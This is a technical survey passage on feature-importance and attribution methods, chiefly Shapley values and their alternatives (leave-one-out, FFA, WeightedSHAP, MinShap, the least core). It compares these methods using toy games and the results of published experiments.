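Verdinelli and Wasserman reject the idea that averaging over submodels solves the problem of correlation. We have seen that averaging can make an important feature look unimportant if there are many copies of it. They show that it can also make an unimportant feature look important. Suppose the outcome is $\gamma$ times the sum of all features except the first, and all $d$ features are perfect copies with variance 1. The first feature isn't in the formula, but it gets an equal share of the explained variance, $\gamma^2(d-1)^2/d$, which is 8.1 with ten features and $\gamma = 1$. (Verdinelli and Wasserman give $\gamma^2d^2$, which is more than the total explained variance.)

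They conclude that for measuring importance over a whole dataset, Shapley values are more complicated and take more computation than leave-one-out scores but "have little to offer" beyond them. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) also focuses on other measures and uses Shapley values only as a benchmark in its simulations.

Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend a slightly modified leave-one-out score. It divides the loss from leaving a feature out by the part of that feature's variance which the other features can't predict:

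$$\psi_j = \frac{E[(\mu(X) - \mu_{-j}(X))^2]}{E[(X_j - E[X_j \mid X_{-j}])^2]}$$

Here $\mu$ is the best prediction from all features, and $\mu_{-j}$ is the best prediction without feature $j$. In a linear model the score is the squared coefficient, however strong the correlation. For a perfect copy the score is 0/0, which is undefined. Verdinelli and Wasserman think this is right, because the data contain no information about how important a perfect copy is, but they accept that others may disagree.

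For $X_1$ in the regression example, the modified score is 0 under one model and 0.36 under the other. This makes it less stable than the average, but a confidence interval would show that both values are consistent with the data. The average stays close to 1/2, and a reader could easily mistake its stability for knowledge about $X_1$.

One could also remove the effect of correlation by calculating the score as if the features were independent. But this correction, which Verdinelli and Wasserman call a "Faustian bargain", requires predictions for combinations of values that hardly ever occur. In one simulation, where one feature was close to three times the square of another, the score was much too small.

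They also suggest a simpler method, which is to leave out groups of correlated features together, starting with one feature and adding the most correlated ones step by step. This distinguishes our two games, because with duplicates the value drops by 1 only when both features are left out, while with the exclusive-or pair it drops by 1 as soon as one is left out.

### Is the Shapley value the most complete summary?

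Covert and colleagues defend the average on different grounds. The value function has $2^d$ values, too many to show, so every method has to summarise them. In their view, the Shapley value is the most complete summary, since it meets all the axioms, gives each feature its own score and divides up the whole value. Leaving out one feature at a time can give scores near zero to a group of correlated features that matter together. Feature selection is coarse, depends on user-chosen settings, and tends to keep only one feature from a correlated group, which may mislead people.

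They add that how much these shortcomings matter depends on the use. They say the importance of the efficiency axiom also depends on the use, since other summaries satisfy different requirements that may suit a given use better.

Shapley values leave out a lot, even though they are the scores whose sums best approximate the values of all subsets under a particular weighting. In both of our games, this approximation gives a single feature a value of 1/2. The true value is 1 for a duplicate and 0 for a member of the exclusive-or pair, so the approximation is 1/2 too low in the first game and 1/2 too high in the second.

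Kumar and colleagues had already questioned whether the axioms suit what people use the scores for. Additivity concerns the sum of two games, and that sum has no obvious meaning for most models. They quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call this axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent" as the others.

Their example extends the exclusive-or game to numbers with a model that multiplies $d$ independent features, each with an average of zero. The expected output is zero as long as any feature is hidden, so the whole prediction appears only when the last feature becomes known. Every feature therefore gets the same score, $f(x)/d$, whatever its own value. At (10, 0.1) the output is 1 and both features score 1/2, but adding 1 to the first feature raises the output to 1.1, while adding 1 to the second raises it to 11.

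Equal credit is reasonable for explaining which factors made the product possible, since the expected output is zero if either is missing, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what to change.

There is some evidence that people misread the scores. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for deployment. They also cite a 2019 experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped people assess whether predictions were correct. They conclude that explanations should start from a specific use instead of a set of axioms. This is a reason not to treat the Shapley value as a general solution, and it applies equally to a best subset.

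### How stable are selected subsets?

If many subsets are nearly tied, small changes should alter which one a method selects. *S-LIME* (2021) tests this by using LIME to explain one prediction of a random forest 100 times, each time using 1,000 newly generated samples to select the five most important features. LIME selected only three features consistently. The forest and the instance never changed, so the variation came entirely from the explanation method.

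Retraining a model can also change its explanations. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) trained text classifiers with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random parts of training. The features that LIME ranked in the top 20% changed with the seed. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) examined models of student success in four online courses and found that importance scores varied far more with the model's seed than with the explanation method's seed.

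However, selection isn't always unstable, since a clear criterion can break many of the ties. *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (2022) describes a model that gives a short rule with each prediction. Across five seeds, 71% of the rules for Yelp reviews were identical, and the rules shared 90% of their conditions on average. The paper attributes this to its training objective, which rewards rules that are accurate over the whole dataset and of a type that people prefer.

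*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that two models can assign the same class to every input and still have arbitrarily different gradients, so their gradient-based feature scores can differ completely.

These results come from different methods and datasets, so they don't establish that selection is generally less stable than averaging. The regression example does show why it can be less stable. When two nearly tied candidates swap ranks, the selected subset changes completely, while an average over both barely changes.

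### Scoring features by the explanations that contain them

One could report all the tied subsets instead of choosing between them. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that many methods return only one minimal sufficient subset. An exception, SIS, returns several but doesn't allow them to overlap. If "tastes good" and "tastes refreshing" are each enough for a positive review, SIS finds only one of the pairs, because both contain "tastes".

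A complete list of minimal sufficient subsets can be too long to read. Suppose a model approves anyone who passes at least 10 of 20 tests, and an applicant passes all 20. Passing any 10 guarantees approval, so there are 184,756 such subsets.

In *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023) therefore condense the list into one score per feature. This score, called formal feature attribution (FFA), is the share of minimal sufficient subsets that contain the feature. A weighted version divides each subset's credit equally among its features, so features in small subsets get more.

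Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, independently propose similar scores, two of which come from the study of voting power. The Holler-Packel index counts the minimal sufficient subsets that contain a feature. The Deegan-Packel index sums 1/size over these subsets, and the responsibility index is the largest of these fractions. They prove that each index is the only one with a certain set of properties.

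In their example, a lender approves an applicant who is over 20 and wants to pay for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. For someone who meets all these conditions, the minimal sufficient subsets are age with purpose, the credit score alone and the bank balance alone. The table compares the scores for this applicant and for our two games, using the value function from the start of this section for the Shapley values:

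| Score | Each duplicate | Each of the exclusive-or pair | Age or purpose | Credit score or bank balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| FFA | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Weighted FFA | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Holler-Packel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deegan-Packel | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Biradar and colleagues say that FFA corresponds to the Holler-Packel index and weighted FFA to the Deegan-Packel index. The only difference is that Yu and colleagues divide both FFA scores by the number of subsets. This doesn't affect the ranking for a single prediction, but it does affect whether a score can distinguish the two games. Only FFA and Deegan-Packel can. Weighted FFA scores always add up to 1, so they must match the Shapley values here.

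A feature with an FFA score of 1 is in every minimal sufficient subset, so changing that feature alone can reverse the decision. A feature with a score of 0 is in none of them. For one income prediction, Yu and colleagues found only two minimal sufficient subsets: education with working hours, and education with marital status. Education is in both, so it scores 1. SHAP and LIME both underrated education and assigned some importance to the person's relationship status, which is in neither subset.

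Adding copies of a feature distorts FFA less than it distorts the Shapley value. When we copied feature 2 in the exclusive-or game, the Shapley value of feature 1 rose from 1/2 to 2/3. Its FFA stayed at 1, and feature 2 and its copy each had an FFA of 1/2.

But these scores can still give credit to inactive features. For our applicant in the two-part model, the approval has two minimal sufficient subsets, $\{X_1, X_2, X_6\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2, X_3, X_4\}$. $X_1$ and $X_2$ therefore have an FFA of 1, while $X_3$ and $X_4$, which the model didn't use, have 1/2, the same as the switch $X_6$. If we explain the exact output of 0.3 instead of the approval, only the first subset remains, and $X_3$ and $X_4$ score zero.

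*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) calls FFA an "unbiased" measure of a feature's influence. That goes too far, because FFA is itself an average. It excludes every insufficient subset, as critics of the Shapley value would like, but it weights all minimal sufficient subsets equally, regardless of their size or how unusual the cases they cover are.

Exact FFA can also be hard to compute. Even deciding whether a feature's score is above zero is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard for some classifiers. Yu and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that keeps finding new subsets until the user stops it, and calculate the scores from the subsets it has found.

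Another difficulty is that FFA counts combinations of values that never occur. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring constraints between features can greatly increase the number of redundant explanations. Ignoring them can also turn one of our games into the other. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and the inputs are always equal. If we allow every combination, both values are necessary at (1, 1), so each has an FFA of 1. If we respect the constraint, either value is enough, so each has an FFA of 1/2. The Shapley values are 1/2 in both cases.

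## Replacing the plain average with another summary

A Shapley value averages a feature's $2^{d-1}$ marginal contributions into one number. We can combine them differently, for example by giving more weight to larger subsets, ignoring subsets that predict badly, or taking the largest or smallest contribution. Since the four axioms allow only one formula, every such change violates at least one axiom.

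### Weights that depend on subset size

The mildest change is to stop giving every subset size the same weight. Let $\Delta_k(i)$ be the average amount that feature $i$ adds to subsets of $k$ other features. A weighted score is then

$$\phi_i^w = \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} w_k\,\Delta_k(i), \qquad w_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

Equal weights of $1/d$ give the Shapley value, and putting all the weight on $k = d-1$ gives the last contribution. Game theorists call scores of this form semivalues. They satisfy every axiom except efficiency, so they needn't add up to the gap between the prediction and the average.

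Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, argue that the efficiency axiom isn't essential for ranking features, because doubling every score violates it without changing the order. Their method explains a single prediction by trying several weightings and keeping the one that does best on a criterion the user chooses.

In their experiments, the criterion is the recovery error. To compute it, one reveals the features in order of absolute score, records after each step how far the expected output is from the prediction, and sums these distances. A good ranking brings the output close to the prediction early.

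They tested this on a linear model with 100 features, where every pair of features had a correlation of 0.6:

| Summary | Recovery error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Last contribution | 1.49 | 9.23 |
| Shapley value | 1.65 | 6.16 |
| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 | 7.90 |

Estimation error measures how far the computed scores are from the exact ones. Last contributions rank the features better than the Shapley value does, but they are harder to estimate. WeightedSHAP's estimation error is between theirs, and its recovery error is about half that of either.

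The comparison favours WeightedSHAP, though, because the method chooses among candidate weightings by recovery error, and the candidates include the Shapley value and the last contribution. It therefore can't do worse than either on that measure. Kwon and Zou report that choosing the weights takes 0.18 seconds per case, which suggests that the weights are chosen separately for each case. If so, some of the improvement comes from picking whichever of several rankings happens to score best.

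Their results on eight real datasets are better evidence, because they also measured how well the top features predicted the true outcomes. The WeightedSHAP ranking generally gave good predictions with fewer features than the Shapley ranking. In a fraud dataset, its top 14 features reached an AUC (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.995, while the AUC for the Shapley ranking stayed below that.

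Weights that depend only on subset size can't single out the subsets that cause false credit. In the two-part model at the instance with $x_3 = 0.6$, let $q$ be the average share of the other features that are already known when a feature is added. $X_3$, which the model doesn't use here, scores $0.3(1-q)$, and $X_1$, which it does use, scores $0.1(1+q)$. Shapley weights have $q = 1/2$, so both score 0.15. Favouring larger subsets puts $X_1$ ahead, but the credit for $X_3$ disappears only when $q = 1$, which means scoring each feature only by its contribution when added last.

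Learning the weights from recovery error can even make the explanation worse. The average output given $X_3$ alone matches the prediction by coincidence. Weightings that favour small subsets rank the features $X_3, X_1, X_2, X_6$ and have a recovery error of 0.25. Last contributions rank $X_1, X_6, X_2$ first and have an error of 0.3. WeightedSHAP would therefore select a weighting that ranks the unused feature $X_3$ first.

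The criterion is at fault. If we sum expected squared deviations instead, the ranking that starts with $X_3$ has an error of 1.19 and the last contributions have an error of 0.89, so the method would choose correctly.

### Averaging only over strong models

Critics of the Shapley value object to subsets that predict badly, so an obvious response is to leave those subsets out. Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models, the method of de Marchi and colleagues, does this for a whole dataset:

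1. Draw random subsets of at least two features, with each size equally common.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure its error on held-out data.
3. Retrain the model without each of its features in turn, and record how much the error rises.
4. Keep only the best-performing subsets (the top 25% in their simulations) and average each feature's rises over them.

In the taxicab game, suppose the cutoff keeps only subsets that reach the full value of 10. Features 1 and 2 then score zero and feature 3 scores 3.8, so the method correctly identifies feature 3 as the only one needed. In the secret-holder game, the error record scores 3 and each display scores 2.5, so the error record ranks first even though it has the lowest Shapley value of the three.

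With two duplicate features, however, the only subset with at least two features is the pair itself. Removing either copy from the pair loses nothing, so both score zero.

De Marchi and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and the strictest cutoff, only features that generate the outcome receive credit. Their proof assumes that every subset with the lowest possible error contains all of these features. This assumption fails when one of them is duplicated, because the copy can replace the original.

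They describe their scores as Shapley values of a value function that counts only strong models. But step 3 compares each strong model with the model that remains after removing a feature, even if that model is weak. The scores therefore don't have to add up to the total value, as the 3.8 in the taxicab game shows, so the method doesn't satisfy efficiency. It doesn't satisfy additivity either, because adding two value functions can change which subsets are strong.

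In tests on six simulated datasets, the method was best or second best on all of them. On the three with strong correlations, de Marchi and colleagues measured the angle between each method's scores and the correct ones, so lower is better:

| Method | Dataset 1 | Dataset 5 | Dataset 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong models only | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| SHAP | 1.03 | 0.45 | 1.33 |

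SHAP is at a disadvantage here because it explains one trained model, while the correct scores describe how the data arose. The comparison also lacks a version of the method that keeps all the subsets, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from ignoring weak models and how much from retraining.

De Marchi and colleagues split each of four real datasets in half and compared the scores from the two halves. On three of the four, the scores from their method agreed more closely than those from leave-one-out, though the researchers point out that consistent scores can still be wrong.

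### The largest contribution

*Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) scores each feature by the most it adds to any subset, rather than by its average contribution. The intended user is someone like a scientist who wants to know which genes are related to a disease. If several genes carry the same information, the scientist wants to see all of them, whereas an engineer checking a trained model cares only about the genes the model uses.

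They show how the Shapley value can mislead this scientist. Three binary features are independent, and the outcome is 1 if feature 1 is present together with feature 2 or feature 3. The value of a subset is the information it provides about the outcome. Feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0.65, and features 2 and 3 have 0.15 each. If the scientist measures feature 1 three more times and includes the copies as features, its score falls to 0.15 and the scores of features 2 and 3 rise to 0.18, so the most important feature ranks last.

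The largest contributions are 0.75 for feature 1 and 0.25 for each of the others, with or without the copies.

Catav and colleagues derive the maximum from three axioms of their own:

- Marginal contribution: a feature's importance is at least its last contribution.
- Elimination: removing other features from the data never raises a feature's importance.
- Minimalism: the importance is the smallest that satisfies the other two axioms.

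For any subset $S$, we can eliminate every feature outside $S$ except the one we are scoring. That feature's importance must then be at least what it adds to $S$ when included last. By elimination, its importance in the full data must be at least that large. Under minimalism, the score is the smallest that meets this requirement for every subset, which is the feature's maximum contribution over all subsets.

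The maximum keeps the symmetry and null player axioms but gives up efficiency and additivity. The scores add up to at least the total value, and usually more. In the example they add up to 1.25 bits, although the three features together provide only 0.95. When we add two value functions, a feature's score under the combined function is at most the sum of its two separate scores, because its largest contribution under each function may be to a different subset.

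One advantage of the maximum is that it identifies the subset where a feature contributes most, which shows the scientist which other features it works with. However, searching only some of the subsets can miss this one and make the score too low.

*Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) rejects the first axiom, arguing that a feature that only helps remove noise from another feature should get no credit when the aim is to explain the data. The thermometer's error record is such a feature. It is independent of the temperature, but the axiom requires it to score at least 3. Someone who wants accurate predictions would agree with the axiom, but someone looking for features related to temperature might not.

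Kwon and Zou also applied the maximum to single predictions, a use it wasn't designed for, and its recovery error was higher than WeightedSHAP's on all eight datasets. In the two-part model, $X_3$ adds 0.3 before we know $X_6$, while $X_1$ never adds more than 0.2, so taking the maximum makes the unused feature $X_3$ look even more important.

### The smallest contribution

Zheng and Raskutti replace the average of a feature's contributions with the minimum. Their method, MinShap, selects features for a whole dataset and treats a feature as redundant if it adds nothing to at least one subset of the others.

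That would be a strange rule in general, because a feature can be useless alone and essential in combination. They therefore assume null monotonicity. If $S$ is contained in $T$, and $\mathrm{VI}_j^S$ is what feature $j$ adds to $S$, then

$$\mathrm{VI}_j^S = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{VI}_j^T = 0$$

In words, a feature that adds nothing to some subset also adds nothing to any larger subset. Otherwise, its contribution may rise and fall as the subset grows.

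Their theorem says that under this condition, a feature's smallest contribution is zero if and only if its last contribution is zero. The proof is short. If the feature adds nothing to some subset, then by null monotonicity it adds nothing to the set of all other features. Conversely, the set of all other features is one of the subsets over which we take the minimum, so if the last contribution is zero, the minimum is too. (This assumes that contributions are never negative.)

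In the chain from $X_1$ through $X_2$ and $X_3$ to the outcome, the Shapley values were 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, although only $X_3$ is needed. What each feature adds depends on which of the others we already know:

| Already known | Added by $X_1$ | Added by $X_2$ | Added by $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Only $X_1$ | – | 1 | 2 |
| Only $X_2$ | 0 | – | 1 |
| Only $X_3$ | 0 | 0 | – |
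| Both other features | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Smallest contribution | 0 | 0 | 1 |

MinShap keeps only $X_3$. In Ma and Tourani's first example, it also drops $S$, which is unneeded but had the highest Shapley value. It keeps $A$, $B$ and $C$ because each adds at least 0.021, the amount it adds when we know only $S$.

Like the maximum, the minimum violates efficiency and additivity, but in the opposite direction. The scores add up to at most the total value, and a feature's score for the sum of two value functions is at least the sum of its scores for each function.

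If the theorem holds, MinShap selects exactly the features that a perfect leave-one-out method would select, so its advantage has to come from estimation. With limited data, a redundant feature's contribution when added last may look positive by chance. MinShap samples many orders, estimates the feature's contribution in each, and tests whether the smallest is clearly above zero. This gives it many chances to detect that the feature is redundant.

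Zheng and Raskutti tested this on four simulated models with 20 features and 3,000 cases. MinShap was more accurate than leave-one-out, the Lasso (a linear regression that sets small coefficients to zero) and a test based on covariances. They also measured how similar the selected sets were across 100 simulations, where 1 means identical:

| Simulated model | MinShap | Leave-one-out | Leave-one-out, repeated on random halves |
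|---|---|---|---|
| Linear terms and products | 0.98 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Nonlinear | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Two switches | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Logistic | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

In the last column, leave-one-out runs on many random halves of the data and keeps the features it selects at least 80% of the time. This makes it about as stable as MinShap and, on three of the four models, about as accurate, but much slower. The results therefore support MinShap more as a faster way to stabilise leave-one-out than as a different idea of importance.

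The minimum can also miss features that matter. In Ma and Tourani's example, the smallest contribution of $A$ is about an eighth of its Shapley value, so detecting it takes more data. With small samples, leave-one-out and the covariance test did better than MinShap, and MinShap's accuracy fell as the number of relevant features grew. Sampling more orders removes more redundant features, but with limited data it also removes more needed ones.

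On real data, MinShap selected small, stable feature sets. For wine quality, it chose the same features in all five training splits and lost almost no accuracy. For California house prices, a random forest with MinShap's three features had a mean squared error of 0.346, compared with 0.316 for the seven features from the covariance test, so some of the discarded features were useful.

Null monotonicity doesn't always hold. Zheng and Raskutti show that it holds if the data follow a causal network without accidental cancellations and the outcome doesn't influence any feature. The thermometer example violates the second condition, because the temperature we want to predict causes the display's reading. The error record adds nothing alone but adds 3 once we know a display's reading. Predicting a disease from its symptoms has the same structure.

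Their simulations hardly test this weakness. In the model with two switches, for instance, the features in each product have a correlation of 0.5 or 0.9, so each one has some predictive value by itself.

They also suggest applying MinShap to the internal components of neural networks, such as attention heads, but haven't tested this yet. Null monotonicity would require these components to work largely independently.

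*Min-Marginal Power Indices for Multi-Objective Feature Selection* (Shi and Zhao, 2026) applies the minimum to a pass-or-fail game, again for a whole dataset. A subset passes if a model trained on it reaches, say, 95% of the full model's performance, so each contribution is −1, 0 or +1. A feature whose minimum is −1 is "harmful" because adding it turned at least one passing model into a failing one, and the method can identify that model. Like MinShap, this index does not satisfy efficiency or additivity.

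Across six datasets, the method removed 12.5% of all features as harmful and changed performance by only −0.0003 on average. Most of the removals came from Madelon, a dataset with many irrelevant features. Removing 43.6% of its features this way raised performance by 0.005, while removing equally many at random lowered it by 0.073. But removing the same number of features with the lowest SHAP scores worked slightly better on Madelon, and Shi and Zhao found no significant difference between the methods overall.

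With ideal predictors, no feature would be harmful, because extra information never hurts. Features are labelled harmful because of overfitting and chance, and trying more subsets produces more of these labels. On Abalone, which has only eight features, Shi and Zhao checked every subset and, on average, labelled more than half of the features harmful. They therefore accept a removal only if the reduced model still performs well on validation data. This check rejected the removals in two of the five Abalone runs.

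### The four summaries compared

The table shows the scores for the taxicab and secret-holder games and for the duplicate and exclusive-or games:

| Game | Best subset | Average | Last | Largest | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxicab | {3} | 1, 3, 6 | 0, 0, 3 | 3, 7, 10 | 0, 0, 3 |
| Secret holder | {1, 2} or {1, 3} | 2, 4, 4 | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Duplicates | {1} or {2} | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
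| Exclusive-or | {1, 2} | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If we keep every feature with a score above zero, none of the four summaries gives the best subset in every game. The average and the largest contribution give it only in the exclusive-or game, the smallest contribution only in the taxicab game, and the last contribution in both.

The average and the maximum keep too many features because they credit a feature for anything it adds to any subset. Using either one to select features assumes that a feature that helps in some subset also helps in the best subset. This assumption is false in the first three games because some features are redundant.

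The last-contribution method assumes that only one smallest subset reaches the full value. The duplicate and secret-holder games each have two such subsets. The two copies can replace each other, as can the two displays, so the method drops both members of each pair.

The minimum requires both a single best subset and null monotonicity. The exclusive-or game has a single best subset but violates null monotonicity, because each feature adds nothing alone but adds 1 when the other is present. The secret-holder game violates both assumptions, and the minimum keeps none of its features.

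Knowing how many features to keep helps. If we keep that many of the highest-scoring features and break ties at random, ranking by last contribution finds a best subset in all four games. Ranking by the average or the maximum still selects the two displays in the secret-holder game.

But this success depends on the games being small. Suppose a model needs two pieces of information, and the data contain two identical copies of each. All four features play the same role, so each summary gives them equal scores. Choosing two at random then gives two copies of the same information a third of the time. A single score per feature can't encode the need for one feature from each pair.

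The minimum helps address the criticism of local explanations by removing the false credit given to $X_3$ in the two-part model. $X_3$ never adds anything once we know $X_6$, so its smallest absolute contribution is zero, while $X_1$ always adds at least 0.1. The minimum also gives $X_6$ a score of zero, because learning $X_6$ first doesn't change the expected output.

### The least core

Game theory also has ways to divide a total that don't summarise marginal contributions. The core, for example, is the set of divisions that give every group of players at least what it could earn alone. This set can be empty, as in the duplicate game, where each feature could earn 1 alone but the total to share is only 1.

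The least core allows every group to fall short by up to the same amount $\varepsilon$, and makes this amount as small as possible. If $v(\varnothing) = 0$, the scores $x_i$ solve

$$\min_{x,\;\varepsilon \ge 0}\ \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in D} x_i = v(D), \qquad \sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge v(S) - \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } S$$

Several sets of scores may solve this problem, so the usual choice is the one with the smallest sum of squares, called the egalitarian least core. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, prove that this solution meets all the usual requirements, including efficiency, except additivity.

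In both the duplicate and the exclusive-or game, the egalitarian least core gives each feature 1/2, just like the Shapley value. The shortfall differs, however, at 1/2 for the duplicates and 0 for the exclusive-or pair. In the taxicab game the scores are (0, 3.5, 6.5), so the unneeded feature 2 gets even more than its Shapley value of 3. In the secret-holder game the scores are (3, 3.5, 3.5), so the error record still ranks last, though by a smaller margin.

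*Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) uses the least core to explain single image classifications. It focuses on contextual distractors, which are parts of an image that lower the score of the correct class when added to the rest of the image. A distractor may still raise the score when most of the image is hidden, and a Shapley value averages the two effects.

The least core limits this credit. Let $C$ be everything in the image except the distractor. The scores in $C$ must add up to at least $v(C) - \varepsilon$, and all the scores together add up to $v(D)$. The distractor's score is therefore at most $v(D) - v(C) + \varepsilon$, which is its contribution when added last, $v(D) - v(C)$, plus the shortfall $\varepsilon$. If that contribution is very negative and the shortfall is small, the distractor can't get a high score.

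To test this, Nagarajan and colleagues added a red marker to all the dog pictures and 30% of the cat pictures in a training set. For each network, they then selected 100 cat pictures in which the marker raised the cat score when little of the cat was visible and lowered it when much of the cat was visible. Among the pictures they compared, the marker's average score per patch for the ResNet-50 network was 0.22 with the Shapley value and 0.04 with the least core. For the ViT-B/16 network, it was 0.42 with the Shapley value and −0.22 with the least core.

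The same pattern appeared in ordinary photographs. For ResNet-50, the average score of 354 distracting regions was 2.34 with the Shapley value and 1.26 with the least core. The Shapley value was higher in 82.5% of cases. In a photograph of a stove, for example, the fire scored 3.60 with the Shapley value and 0.85 with the least core. For randomly placed control regions, the least core scores were slightly higher than the Shapley values, so the least core doesn't lower every score.

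They chose the distracting regions because their effect changed sign, so the result doesn't apply to images in general. It is also unclear how much credit these regions should get, since they raise the score in some contexts.

A weighted average can have much the same effect. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave more weight to large subsets, the marker's score fell to its least core value and eventually below it. They object that such weights can hide a feature's real contribution in smaller contexts. The least core uses no weights, but it has a constraint for every subset, so in practice one has to sample the constraints. Work they cite found that this sampling can make harmful features harder to identify.

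The least core doesn't remove the false credit in the two-part model. At the instance with $x_3 = 0.6$, knowing $X_3$ alone raises the expected output by 0.3, so $X_3$ must receive at least $0.3 - \varepsilon$. Adding $X_3$ last contributes nothing, so it can receive at most $\varepsilon$. The smallest possible shortfall $\varepsilon$ is therefore 0.15, which gives $X_3$ a score of 0.15, the same as its Shapley value. The egalitarian solution gives 0.1 to $X_1$, 0.05 to $X_2$ and nothing to $X_6$, so $X_3$ has the highest score even though it is unused.

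This is consistent with the theory of Nagarajan and colleagues, which concerns features that are harmful in the full context. $X_3$ has no effect in that context, and the bound on its score is no lower than the average.

### Giving up additivity

Verdinelli and Wasserman see no reason to expect importance to be additive, especially when features interact. In an example from Li and colleagues, the Shapley value gives the best possible ranking for each of two four-player value functions but the worst possible ranking for their sum.

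Inclusion AUC scores a ranking by adding the players in order and summing the value after each step. A value function can provably be changed so that the best ranking changes but the Shapley values stay the same, so no method based on Shapley values could distinguish the two functions.

Their alternative explains one prediction and gives up both additivity and efficiency. It looks for scores $x_i$ and a constant $b$ whose sums come as close as possible to the values of all subsets:

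$$\min_{x,\,b}\ \sum_{S} \Bigl|\, b + \sum_{i \in S} x_i - v(S) \Bigr|^p$$

With $p = 2$, the result is the Banzhaf value, a semivalue that gives every subset the same weight. Larger values of $p$ put more emphasis on the subsets with the worst fit, and as $p$ goes to infinity only the largest error counts. For more than two features, additivity fails for every $p$ above 1 except 2.

Li and colleagues compared six nonlinear methods, including the egalitarian least core, with eleven semivalues on small tree models for twelve datasets. A nonlinear method had the highest inclusion AUC on ten datasets, but which one varied. Because the best method isn't known in advance, testing a single fixed method is a fairer comparison. The nonlinear method with $p = 5$ beat every semivalue on eight datasets.

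These methods still can't distinguish duplicates from an exclusive-or pair. For any $p$ above 1, the best fit gives each feature 1/2 in both games. Its error is 1/4 in size for every subset, with opposite signs in the two games.

Inclusion AUC is also a doubtful measure of an explanation, because it favours rankings that make the output as high as possible rather than close to the prediction. In the two-part model at $x_3 = 0.6$, the best ranking by this measure starts with $X_3$ and then adds $X_1$ and $X_2$, which raises the expected output to 0.45, although the prediction is 0.3. $X_6$ comes last because it determines which formula applies, and including it earlier would lower the expected output.
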